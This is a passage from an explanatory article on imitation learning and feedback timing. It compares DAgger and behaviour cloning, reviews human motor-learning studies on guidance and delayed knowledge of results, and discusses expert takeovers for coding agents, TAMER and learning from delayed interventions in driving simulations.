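This grows with the square of T. (The published bound is a rounder and looser T²ε.)

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the formula gives 50.5 wrong actions. The exact worst case is about 37, because the probability of an error by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which is less than 0.01t. So a policy that is right 99% of the time in the expert's states may be wrong more than a third of the time when it acts alone.

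Now suppose a policy has the same 1% error rate in the states it reaches by its own actions. An error no longer makes the next one more likely, and the expected number of wrong actions is Tε.

| Steps in the task | Wrong actions if the 1% applies only in the expert's states (worst case) | Wrong actions if the 1% applies in the policy's own states |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
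| 50 | 10.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1.0 |

The number of wrong actions doesn't show how much each one adds to the total cost. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues start with an imagined run in which the expert takes every step, then hand the steps to the policy one at a time. Each step handed over adds at most uε to the expected cost, so once the policy takes all T steps, its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε. If the expert can undo any error in five steps, u is about 5, and the bound in the example is 5. If the robot can drop and break the mug, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

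The comparison also assumes that the policy can reach the same low error rate in both sets of states. The states the policy itself visits are likely to be more varied, so reaching that rate there may take a larger network or many more labels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly notes that the improved bounds depend on how low an error the learner can achieve in the states it visits, and that they don't guarantee good performance from limited data.

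### DAgger and its fading teacher

DAgger tries to lower the error rate in the policy's own states. Each round i has four steps:

1. The system runs the task. At each step it executes the expert's action with probability β_i and the current policy's action otherwise.
2. The expert labels every state in the run with the right action, whichever action the system executed.
3. The new pairs of states and labels join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
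4. The optimiser trains the next policy on the whole dataset.

In the first round β is usually 1, so the expert chooses every action and the data are ordinary demonstrations. After the last round, the engineers keep the policy that did best in validation runs.

Ross and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space. A person supplied the right steering for each image. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 images per round, and from round 15 its policy never fell off the track.

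In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The behaviour-cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from a distance, so its recordings had no examples of what to do right next to one. Ross and colleagues also compared schedules for β, the planner's share of control. Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250, when the planner acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when they halved its share every round. When they multiplied the share by 0.9 every round, progress was much slower, and the policy was still improving after 20 rounds. Averaged over those rounds, the planner's share was 5%, 10% and 44% under the three schedules.

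Halving the planner's share of actions therefore gained less than 2% over stopping its actions abruptly. Ross and colleagues suggest that early policies left Mario stuck in one place, which filled the dataset with nearly identical states. An occasional action from the planner freed Mario and produced more varied data.

The decay of β resembles the faded schedules in human experiments, but it reduces the expert's control rather than the frequency of feedback. The expert still labels every state in every round, so a DAgger learner gets feedback at a relative frequency of 100% throughout. DAgger's success is therefore no evidence that agents benefit from less frequent correction, although it does suggest that a teacher should give up control fairly early.

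The theory places stricter conditions on expert control than on expert labels. DAgger's guarantee requires β, the probability that the expert acts at a given step, to average toward zero as the number of rounds grows. Even a small β matters in a long task, because the probability that the expert never acts in a run of T steps is (1 − β)^T. With β = 0.01 and T = 100, the expert acts at least once in 63% of runs.

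Randomly switching between the policy's actions and the expert's works better when the expert is a planning program than when it is a person. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. A supervisor whose controller works on only half the time steps can't feel the effect of their own steering. Many later methods therefore let the person decide when to take over.

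### When recordings are enough

For years, researchers saw the quadratic bound as a strong reason to prefer interaction over recordings. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is smaller than it seemed. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the penalty of −ln π(s,a). Instead of counting errors at each step, they looked at how likely a whole run is to depart from the expert's. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and up to constant factors, the expected loss is

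$$\frac{T \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent. This grows in proportion to T. The worked example held the error rate at 1% per step however long the task was, but a longer recording also contains more examples to learn from.

Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues proved that no interactive method can do better in general without further assumptions. Their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game were consistent with this. When they scaled rewards to be comparable, longer tasks led to the same loss or slightly less.

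The main condition is that the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. A robot with a single camera can't fully copy a person who sees the whole table, and a small language model can't fully copy a large one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) proves that an interactive learner can succeed even then, if it can represent how good each action is for the expert. No method that uses recordings alone can guarantee this without stronger assumptions. The paper's algorithm, OVI, beat both behaviour cloning and DAgger in simulated control tasks, by the widest margin when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

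Interaction also helps when the teacher is careless. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the expert sometimes takes a random action, and the learner has to match what the expert would do without these slips. If slips occur on 5% of steps, only about 0.6% of 100-step recordings contain none. Sriraman and colleagues proved that once slips are common enough to affect a typical run, the number of recordings a learner needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the expert instead gives corrections in the states the learner reaches, the number needed grows at most with the square of the length, because a slip in a label doesn't alter the rest of the run.

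Human demonstrators make mistakes, and robots rarely perceive everything their teachers perceive. Correcting the mug robot during its own attempts is therefore still likely to help it more than the same number of extra demonstrations, even if errors do not always grow with the square of the task's length.

### Guiding people's movements

Takeovers closely resemble physical guidance in human learning, where a coach or a device holds the learner to the right movement. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* (Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, 1994), people practised movements to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results, given at either a high or a faded frequency. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst retention. In the transfer test, both high-frequency groups were the least accurate.

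The guidance was a physical block at the target. According to a later paper, *It Pays to Go Off-Track* (Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan, 2016), participants reported that they moved quickly to the target without concentrating on where to stop. This fits the idea that they neglected their own signals. It also fits covariate shift, because people who run into a block never overshoot and so never practise correcting an overshoot. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

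Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a device keeps errors small or makes them larger. They had 27 adults trace a winding curve on a screen 100 times with a stylus attached to a small robot arm. For nine people, a spring-like force pulled the stylus back whenever it strayed more than 0.8 mm from the curve. For another nine, a weaker force pushed it farther away, and the rest felt no force. Everyone saw their trace and time after each attempt.

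The people who were pushed away made the largest errors in practice, averaging about 2.0 mm compared with 0.8 mm in each of the other groups. A day later, without any forces, they were significantly more accurate than the people whom the device had pulled back (p = .016). They also did better on a mirror image of the curve (p = .009). The group that felt no force came in between, and didn't differ significantly from either of the others on the retention test.

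The groups were tiny, and the next day they didn't differ significantly on the main measure, a combined score for speed and accuracy. Williams and colleagues consider the results inconclusive on the guidance hypothesis, because pulling people back was not clearly worse than leaving them alone. During practice, the device made people faster but not more accurate. They took under 10 seconds per curve, compared with about 16 for those who felt no force, perhaps because they trusted the spring to keep them on the line.

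One of Williams and colleagues' explanations would apply equally well to a robot. People who practise with a spring may learn to control the hand and spring together, and this skill no longer fits once the spring is gone. The pushing force, meanwhile, gave people far more practice at getting back to the line. Engineers use a similar technique in imitation learning. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* describes DART, which reduces covariate shift by collecting demonstrations with some noise around the expert's best actions. The expert has to recover from small disturbances, so the demonstrations include recoveries.

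### Experiments that vary how often agents get feedback

Few experiments have varied the frequency of feedback to an agent while keeping everything else the same. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Tasks*, did so with simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. The teacher was a simple rule that checked some of the movements. If a checked movement had taken the hand away from the target, the arm undid it and tried another. The probability of a check ranged from 0 to 0.99 in eleven steps, with 20 arms at each level. All tests took place without the teacher, so they resembled the retention tests given to people.

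No single feedback frequency was best in every case. When a small humanoid robot's arm had two moving joints, more feedback was generally better, and with a frequency of 0.7 or higher the arm eventually reached every target. With four joints, very frequent feedback cut the failure rate by about 50 percentage points early in training but made performance worse by the end. The lowest failure rate at a frequency of 0.99 was about 3 percentage points higher than without feedback.

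The largest effect appeared in an industrial arm with seven joints. When the fastest learners were missing only 10% of targets, the arms with a feedback frequency of 0.99 were failing about 81 percentage points more often than arms with no teacher. They later recovered and finished slightly ahead of the arms without feedback, but arms with a frequency of 0.5 did better still.

Harnack and colleagues suspect that the teacher made training too easy. It hardly ever let the hand move away from the target, so the arm rarely reached poor positions and didn't learn to recover from them. Without the teacher, the arm reached those positions constantly. This is another case of the takeover problem, which the teacher made worse by preventing bad states without providing labels for them. DAgger's expert, by contrast, lets the policy enter such states and then supplies the right action.

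Harnack and colleagues tested a changing frequency by training an industrial arm with two moving joints, first without feedback, then with a feedback frequency of 0.5 from epoch 14 and 0.99 from epoch 18. Over the whole of training, this schedule did better than any of the fixed frequencies they compared it with. It increases feedback over time, whereas fading reduces it. But it isn't a general rule, because the best early frequency ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across the five arms, depending partly on how much the teacher simplified the task. The best early frequencies lowered an untrained arm's failure rate to between 78% and 95% of its level without feedback. Harnack and colleagues tuned the learning settings for arms without a teacher, which may have put arms with frequent feedback at a disadvantage.

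Human feedback can be almost continuous without causing this problem if it only scores what the agent does. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people trained agents to play three simple computer games. Each person watched for ten minutes and moved a mouse up and down to rate the agent's performance from moment to moment. The system added this rating to the game's own reward. It also trained a second network to predict the person's ratings, and these predictions replaced the person's feedback for another ten minutes of training.

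In the two harder games, which involved searching a maze, agents trained with GUIDE had a success rate up to 30 percentage points higher than with the game's reward alone. In a bowling game, GUIDE made little difference. The agents never received the ratings as input and always chose their own actions, and tests in new mazes without any ratings showed no sign of dependence. Zhang and colleagues also compared GUIDE with a method that used occasional "good" or "bad" signals, but the two methods also differed in how the agent learned from the feedback, so the comparison doesn't show that continuous feedback is better than occasional feedback.

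### Corrections for language-model agents

A coding agent's state includes the whole transcript so far, so an early search in the wrong folder affects everything the model reads afterwards. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far student models drifted from the stronger expert model they had learned to copy. They ran the models repeatedly on ten software tasks, converted the transcripts into lists of numbers representing their content, and measured the distance between students and expert at each turn. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then more slowly after that.

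As a remedy, Lauffer and colleagues let the student start a task and had a stronger model take over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The stronger model received the transcript so far but wasn't told that a different model had written it. In one example, the student failed to find a bug in 29 turns, and the stronger model then found and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and removed those in which the agent repeated itself.

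They then trained the student on these runs with its own turns masked, meaning that the model still read those turns but they did not count toward the loss. The student could therefore learn to recover from its mistakes without learning to make them. The larger of two students, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), solved 31.2% of tasks before this training, 31.8% after training without masking, and 40.0% after training with masking. Masking made no difference for the smaller student, which had 7 billion parameters.

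On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the smaller student solved 14% more problems and the larger one 13% more when trained with takeovers than when trained only on the stronger model's complete runs. The larger student solved 23 more problems after training on 961 takeovers and 961 complete runs than after training on 2,000 complete runs. Mixing takeovers and complete runs worked better than using either alone, and later takeovers seemed to help slightly more than early ones. The method doesn't have DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the stronger model's actions, not the student's, produce the states after the takeover.

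Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared a single takeover with DAgger's original mixing. With a single takeover, the student acted for a random number of turns, up to 40, and then the teacher finished the task. With the original mixing, a random draw at every turn determined which of them acted. In both cases, the teacher labeled every turn, including the student's. The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. The table shows the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified problems each student solved. Models this small are far from the best available, so the scores are useful only for comparing training methods.

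| Training method | 4-billion student | 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Random draw at every turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

In on-policy distillation, the student does the whole task alone, and training moves its probabilities for each word or symbol towards the teacher's. It was the strongest of the existing methods, and turn-by-turn mixing beat it by 3.9 percentage points (18 problems) with one student and 3.6 points (17 problems) with the other. By a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent, chance could easily produce a difference of about 3 points, so either margin alone would be weak evidence. The similar margins for both students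 make the evidence somewhat stronger.

Li and colleagues also looked for covariate shift directly, by comparing the smaller student's probabilities with the teacher's on transcripts the student produced. When the student only copied the teacher's runs, the gap shrank at first and then grew as training went on. With either kind of mixing, it stayed small.

The schedule was far from the one DAgger's theory calls for. The teacher took all the turns in the first round, 80% in the second, and 60% in the remaining three. At 60%, the student takes fewer than two turns in a row on average before the teacher steps in, so it rarely sees the results of a long series of its own decisions. The method worked well anyway, which suggests that a learner can benefit from brief visits to its own states. Li and colleagues report results for this schedule only, so it is unknown whether a final share of 30% or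 zero would have been better.

The results for on-policy distillation don't answer that question either. The student had full control, and it did worse than with turn-by-turn mixing, especially early on. After about 3,000 training samples, it solved 13% of a set of 100 problems, compared with 20% for mixing. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak students getting stuck before they reached any state worth learning from, much as Mario did at the obstacle. But the two methods also use different losses, so the gap may not be due to the teacher's share of control.

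The teachers in both studies were models, which can supply far more labels than a person can. Li and colleagues collected five rounds of 512 runs. If each run lasted 30 turns, that would come to about 77,000 labels, and a programmer who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,300 hours. A human teacher has to leave most states unlabelled, and the methods that *Physical AI* surveys differ mainly in whether the person or the robot chooses which states to label.

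## How soon after an error should the correction come?

When Schmidt and Shapiro delayed knowledge of results (KR) for people, those who had to wait tended to remember more. But they also note that delayed reinforcement seriously degrades learning in animals. Animal trainers respond at once, because an animal may associate a late reward or scolding with whatever it is doing by then.

### Delay before feedback, after it, and over several attempts

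Suppose a blindfolded learner throws a dart, hears eight seconds later where it landed, and throws again five seconds after that. The eight seconds are the KR delay, and the five are the post-KR interval. If the coach instead waits until the learner has thrown several more darts, that is a trials delay. Unlike a long KR delay, a trials delay has other attempts in between, so the learner has to remember which throw the feedback is about. A delay can also have a practical purpose. *Feedback Techniques in Computer-Based Simulation Training* (Wijewickrema, Ma and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a surgical simulator that holds back its analysis of a trainee's skill until the analysis is reliable enough.

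During the delay before knowledge of results (KR) arrives, learners can judge the attempt from what they felt, and during the post-KR interval they can plan the next one. *Effects of duration and activity during the post-KR interval on motor learning* describes a traditional assumption that people learn to the extent that they use KR to reduce their error. If so, the post-KR interval should be long enough for planning and free from other tasks. When an experiment keeps the time between attempts fixed, a longer KR delay leaves less time for planning.

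The most studied way to delay feedback by a number of trials is summary KR (knowledge of results). Learners make a set of, say, ten attempts and get feedback on each one only after finishing the set (Schmidt, Young and colleagues, 1989). Schmidt and Shapiro report that people who got summaries of longer sets did worse during practice but much better on a retention test. Lavery found a similar pattern in 1962 with sets of 20.

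Besides delaying feedback, a summary of ten results lets the learner tell a constant error from random scatter. If the random part of each throw's miss has standard deviation σ, the random part of the average of ten misses has a standard deviation of about 0.32σ. A learner who corrects the average therefore makes far fewer needless changes than one who corrects every miss, so the benefit may come from the averaging rather than the delay.

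### Eight seconds of waiting

The best-known experiment on KR delay is by Swinnen, Schmidt, Nicholson and Shapiro (1990). Bulletproof Musician's blog post *How Being Too Quick to Offer Feedback Can Degrade Learning* gives the main results. The 76 students practised a movement 90 times, trying to make it last exactly 1,000 milliseconds. One group saw its time the instant each movement ended, and another saw it eight seconds later. A third group also waited eight seconds, but had to estimate its time before seeing it.

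The groups did about equally well during practice and in a test without feedback ten minutes later. In a second test two days later, the average error was 157 milliseconds for people who had seen their times instantly, 131 for those who had waited, and 91 for those who had waited and made an estimate.

Schmidt and Shapiro's report appears to contain an earlier account of the same experiment, with 78 students. Attempts were always 13 seconds apart, so students who got instant KR had all 13 seconds to plan the next attempt, while the others had only five. The extra planning time evidently didn't make up for the lack of a delay. Schmidt and Shapiro argue that people who see the result immediately have no reason to judge the movement themselves, so they don't learn to detect their own errors.

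The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The significant result comes from a test of all three groups together (p < .05), which doesn't show that the delay alone helped. In a follow-up with 60 students and a nine-second delay, instant KR again led to the largest errors after two days, averaging 120 milliseconds, compared with 60 for students who only waited and 78 for those who also estimated. Scores within some groups varied so much that the difference was not significant.

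Asking people to estimate their errors helped in only two of Schmidt and Shapiro's four experiments, and in one of those it helped only the men. In a questionnaire after another experiment, most of the people who were not told to estimate their errors said they had done so anyway. If that is typical, asking people to estimate would add little, but instant KR could still do harm by leaving them no time to estimate.

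Other evidence suggests that learners use the KR delay. People sometimes learn more when they can choose which attempts to get KR on, but Carter and Ste-Marie (2016) found in *An interpolated activity during the knowledge-of-results delay interval eliminates the learning advantages* that this benefit disappeared when learners had to do something else during the delay. Delaying feedback can also help with mental skills. In one experiment on learning to program, people who got delayed feedback made fewer errors, spent less time on the task and corrected more of their own errors than people who got immediate feedback. The researchers suspected that immediate feedback had competed for working memory.

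### When milliseconds matter

But delay slows sensorimotor adaptation, the largely automatic process by which people adjust when their movements stop having the usual results. In the classic demonstration, people put on prism glasses that shift everything they see to one side. They miss the target at first, but reach it accurately after a few dozen attempts. In 1995, Kitazawa and colleagues estimated that showing people the result of each reach 50 milliseconds late halves the rate at which they adapt, whereas the delay that seemed to help in the timing experiment was 8 seconds.

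The two tasks probably use different mechanisms. Adaptation relies on the brain comparing predicted and actual sensations, which presumably works best when the two arrive close together. People can remember and reason about a KR message such as "120 milliseconds too slow", so it doesn't have to arrive while a prediction is still active.

Although adaptation depends on prompt feedback, the brain doesn't seem to store exactly when an error occurred during a movement. In three experiments published in 2026, 33 people in total moved a handle towards a target while watching a cursor. A robotic device kept the handle on a straight path, which let the researchers measure any sideways push. During some reaches the cursor jumped to one side, and after about 156 milliseconds people began to push the other way. They pushed that way again on the next reach, when the cursor was hidden, which showed that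 they had learned from the jump.

After a jump during one reach, the learned push on the next reach always began just before the hand started to move, whether the jump had come near the start or the end of the first. According to a long-standing theory, the brain uses the correction within a movement as a template for the next attempt. This timing suggests that the brain doesn't simply replay the correction a fixed amount earlier, because a late jump should then produce a late push.

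In the third experiment, the cursor jumped to one side and then sometimes jumped back or across to the other side. People's immediate corrections followed both jumps, but the timing of the learned push did not. The size of the learned push depended closely on how hard people were still pushing as they held the handle at the target at the end of the reach, and the immediate burst of correction predicted it poorly. The steady push at the end may only reflect the same error signal that drives learning, so these results don't show that it causes the learning.

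### Signals during the movement

Feedback can also arrive before the movement is over. Vassiliadis and colleagues tested this in *Real-time reinforcement for human-machine interface control* (Neuron, June 2026). Their five experiments had 106 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists reveal a simple feedback tweak that could improve human-machine interface control*).

In most of the experiments, people squeezed a grip to keep a cursor inside a moving target for seven seconds. The target turned green when they were doing better than their recent average and red when they were doing worse. In control trials, the colours were random. Sometimes people could see the cursor throughout, and sometimes for only about 35% of the time.

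The true colours helped a lot when the cursor was mostly hidden, but only slightly when it was always visible. Healthy young adults also remembered the skill better after practising with the colours, but only if the cursor had been mostly hidden. A second group of 24 people showed the same improvement in control during practice. So did 40 people in an experiment who moved the cursor by tensing their biceps, while a small device pressed on the palm to replace the missing sense of movement.

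The results for 18 stroke survivors were less encouraging. The colours improved their control when the cursor was mostly hidden but made it worse when they could see it throughout, perhaps because the extra signal was distracting. The improvement disappeared once the colours were removed. Some conditions involved fewer than 20 attempts, so the training may have been too short to have a lasting effect.

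These results seem to conflict with the experiment in which people followed a live force trace and performed extremely poorly without it. One likely reason is that a trace shows people how much harder to squeeze, whereas a green target only confirms that their current force is about right, so they still have to find that force themselves and keep it steady. The analysis by Vassiliadis and colleagues fits this explanation, since people with little visual information mainly used the colours to repeat what had just worked. According to *A simple color cue helps people learn to use prosthetic devices* (Papageorgiou, 2026), the researchers see the method as a way to use the brain's natural ability to learn from reward.

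The best delay for human learners depends on what they can sense without help. If they can feel roughly how an attempt went, waiting a few seconds before giving KR lets them judge it themselves. If they can sense very little, waiting doesn't help, and a signal during the movement may be the only useful information they get.

### Which action was the signal about?

In agent training, delay makes it harder to work out which earlier action a signal is about, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the mug robot receives a new command every 0.2 seconds and the supervisor takes half a second to press a "bad" button. By then the robot has moved on to later commands, so an algorithm that assigns the signal to the latest command will usually pick the wrong one. The policy also doesn't use the delay to judge its own performance.

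Knox and Stone addressed this in 2009 with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method in which a person trains an agent with signals of approval and disapproval. TAMER learns to predict the person's signal for each action in each state, and the agent picks the action with the best prediction. To handle the delay, it divides each signal among recent actions according to how likely a person is to react after that much time. If f is the probability density of reaction times, an action that lasted from time t₁ to time t₂ gets this share of a signal that arrives at time t:

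$$c = \int_{t-t_2}^{t-t_1} f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the supervisor's reactions take 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, 50% take 0.4 to 0.6, and 20% take 0.6 to 0.8. The robot carries out the commands "forward", "left", "down" and "close", and the supervisor presses "bad" (−1) just as the last one ends. On the next attempt the robot goes right instead of left, and the supervisor presses "good" (+1) at the same point. A simplified version of TAMER keeps one value for each command, starting at 0. To predict each signal, it multiplies each command's value by that command's share of the signal and adds the results. It then changes each value by the prediction error times that command's share.

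| Command | Time before the signal | Share of the signal | Value after "bad" | Value after "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.6–0.8 s | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| Left (first attempt only) | 0.4–0.6 s | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Right (second attempt only) | 0.4–0.6 s | 0.5 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Down | 0.2–0.4 s | 0.3 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Close | 0–0.2 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the first signal, "forward" and "down" get some of the penalty although neither caused the error. The second signal almost completely cancels it, because both commands also appear in the good attempt. Together, the two signals leave a clear preference for "right" over "left". An algorithm that gave the latest command all the credit would have penalized "close" and then rewarded it, and would have learned nothing about whether to go left or right.

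This works only if the assumed reaction times are roughly right. A supervisor who sees the arm drift may wait three seconds to see whether it recovers, and a distribution centred on half a second will then attribute the correction to actions well after the drift began.

### What a late takeover leaves out

The other problem is missing data. Suppose a self-driving car slowly drifts out of its lane, and the supervisor always takes over when it is 1.5 metres off course and steers it back. The training data then include what to do at 1.5 metres, but they include the car at half a metre only when it is already heading back towards the lane. They contain no example of what to do when the car is half a metre off course and still moving outwards. A policy that copies these data may well learn to drift to 1.5 metres and then recover, over and over.

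Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much delay matters using Humanoid, a simulated human-like body that learns to move without falling. Humanoid is too complicated for a person to steer, so a trained policy acted as the expert. They trained agents with HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), in which the expert decides when to take over and the agent learns from the expert's actions. The datasets were the same size but differed in how late the expert had intervened. The average reward was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay.

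This result could have been different, because training data that include recoveries usually help, and late takeovers contain some dramatic recoveries. Lauffer and colleagues' coding agents even seemed to benefit slightly more from later takeovers than from early ones, but those takeovers came late in the task, not necessarily long after an error.

### Learning from delayed interventions

Zhu and colleagues' own method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), tries to make late takeovers more useful. It assumes that every action a in a state s has a cost c*(s,a), which only the expert knows. The expert takes over at time t if the costs within a window of the last w steps add up to more than a threshold α:

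$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that w is 30 and each step of a slow drift costs 0.1. An expert with a threshold of 1 takes over at the eleventh step, and one with a threshold of 2.5 at the twenty-sixth. An expert with a threshold of 4 never takes over, because the costs in the window never total more than 3.1. A sudden swerve that costs 5 makes all three take over immediately. The threshold acts as a tolerance, and a high one can represent either a distracted expert or a patient one.

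LfDI trains a second network to estimate the hidden cost by comparing stretches of driving. If one stretch ended in a takeover at a threshold of 3 and another passed without a takeover at a threshold of 1, the first had a total cost of more than 3 and the second at most 1, so the first was worse. If the thresholds were swapped, the first stretch's cost would only be known to be above 1 and the second's to be at most 3, so either could be worse. LfDI therefore compares two stretches only if the one with the takeover had an equal or higher threshold.

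Let C_i be the total cost that the network estimates for the stretch that ended in a takeover, and C_j its estimate for the other one. The network's probability that the first is worse is

$$P(i \text{ worse than } j) = \frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

and the preference loss is −ln P. With estimates of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the network has them the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31.

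These comparisons also help with credit assignment. A takeover doesn't show which of the previous 30 steps was at fault, but harmless steps tend to appear in stretches without a takeover too. Penalizing them would worsen the fit to those comparisons, so the learner tends to penalize actions that occur mostly before takeovers. TAMER requires an estimate of how quickly people react, whereas LfDI requires only a rough estimate of how late each takeover was.

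The comparisons alone leave the costs too loosely defined, so LfDI also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the expert wherever the expert acted, and to choose actions with a low estimated cost in every state, including those before a takeover. This gives it some guidance about the drift even though nobody has demonstrated what to do in those states.

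The method needs a threshold for every takeover, and people are poor at giving exact numbers. Zhu and colleagues therefore asked their human experts to choose from four coarse labels, which an expert could also assign later, once all the data were in:

| Label | What had happened by the time of the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or a small deviation |
| 2 | A serious mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, a large slowdown or a clear missed opportunity |
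| 3 | A critical state in which only an immediate takeover could prevent failure |
| 4 | A crash, or a takeover too late to prevent failure |

The researchers asked experts to tolerate larger errors as the policy improved, but many corrections came late for other reasons. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time, and sometimes they waited to see whether the car would recover.

### Results on the road

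People supervised three simulated driving tasks: going as far as possible on a busy highway, getting through a roundabout, and turning left across traffic. A run failed if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle.

Zhu and colleagues compared LfDI with HG-DAgger and three other methods. The first, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) by Spencer and colleagues, assumes that experts take over promptly. In the second, clip comparison, a person judged which of two recorded stretches was worse, for at least as many pairs as there were takeovers. The third, the noisy-expert method, used only LfDI's noise-based cost estimates.

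| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failed | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed | Left turn: completed | Left turn: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| Clip comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65% | 32% | 51% | 46% |
| Noisy expert | 381 | 84% | 56% | 40% | 50% | 45% |

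The largest gain was on the highway, which also had the most takeovers to learn from, more than 2,200. Slower driving alone can't explain the difference. LfDI's cars drove about 5% more slowly than HG-DAgger's, but the noisy-expert cars were slower still and failed 84% of the time. At the left turn, LfDI failed somewhat less often but didn't complete more turns. Other simulated cars often crashed and blocked the junction, which limited how many turns any method could complete.

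Some of LfDI's advantage also came from information that HG-DAgger didn't use. The researchers let the policy drive without supervision for a while and automatically gave every failure the label 4. Without these extra runs, LfDI failed on the highway 50% of the time. The failure rate also rose, to 58%, when Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' labels with the level of delay they had asked the experts for. Both figures are still well below 83%, the lowest failure rate of any other method. Without the noise-based constraint on costs, however, LfDI failed in 99% of runs.

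The Humanoid results give a better idea of how well LfDI can make up for delay. With only 150 takeovers and a high delay, LfDI reached an average reward of 3,863, compared with 3,344 for HG-DAgger and 3,739 for clip comparisons. These averages have standard deviations of over 300, so the lead over clip comparisons is weak evidence. When the expert intervened early, HG-DAgger reached 4,165. On that evidence, LfDI recovers a little over 60% of the reward lost to the delay, and taking over promptly still helps more than using a sophisticated method to learn from late takeovers.

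### The moment of correction as evidence

The timing of a correction may also help a robot work out what the person wants. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this with data from 120 people who had each supervised a robot arm for an hour while it placed shaped blocks in coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one, and people could correct it by moving the gripper by hand. They made 3,585 corrections, believing that the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed routes.

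A network first learned to predict when people would step in, given the arm's planned route and the true goal. Wang and colleagues then applied Bayes' rule to run the prediction in reverse. If all goals g are equally likely beforehand, the probability of each one, given a route ξ and a correction at time t_c, is proportional to how well it explains the timing:

$$P(g \mid t_c,\xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g,\xi)$$

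Suppose the arm is moving towards the red hole. If the block belongs in the blue hole, a person has a 30% chance of stepping in around the third second. If it belongs in the green hole, which is nearly in line with the red one, the chance is 10%. If these are the only two possibilities and were equally likely beforehand, a person stepping in around the third second makes blue 75% likely, even before they move the gripper.

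Wang and colleagues combined this with where people took hold of the gripper and which direction they first moved it. For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned movement, the combination was better at finding the goal than either kind of information alone. A robot could use such an early guess to start helping before the person finishes the correction.

The advantage disappeared once the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, and adding timing then made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. Many people waited until the end of the movement, when the gripper was already near the goal, so timing could add little. Timing also didn't help when the robot could use the place where people let go, because that was usually very close to the goal. Timing might help more in more complicated tasks.

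The prediction network's results also give some idea of why people step in. The network used seven features of the arm's motion and predicted better than one that used only the efficiency of the route. Removing the distance to the goal mostly improved its predictions, but some got worse without the feature for whether the arm was heading straight for the goal. People apparently paid more attention to whether the arm was moving as they expected than to how far it still had to go.

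The timing of a correction is therefore an imperfect measure of how bad an error is. In the study that produced these data, people tended to intervene earlier when the robot looked more competent, and some of those corrections were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues assumed the opposite, that experts wait longer as a policy improves because they trust it to recover. Both could be true of different tasks, but a method that assumes people always tolerate the same amount of error before taking over would be wrong for at least one of them.

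### Preferences from before and after a correction

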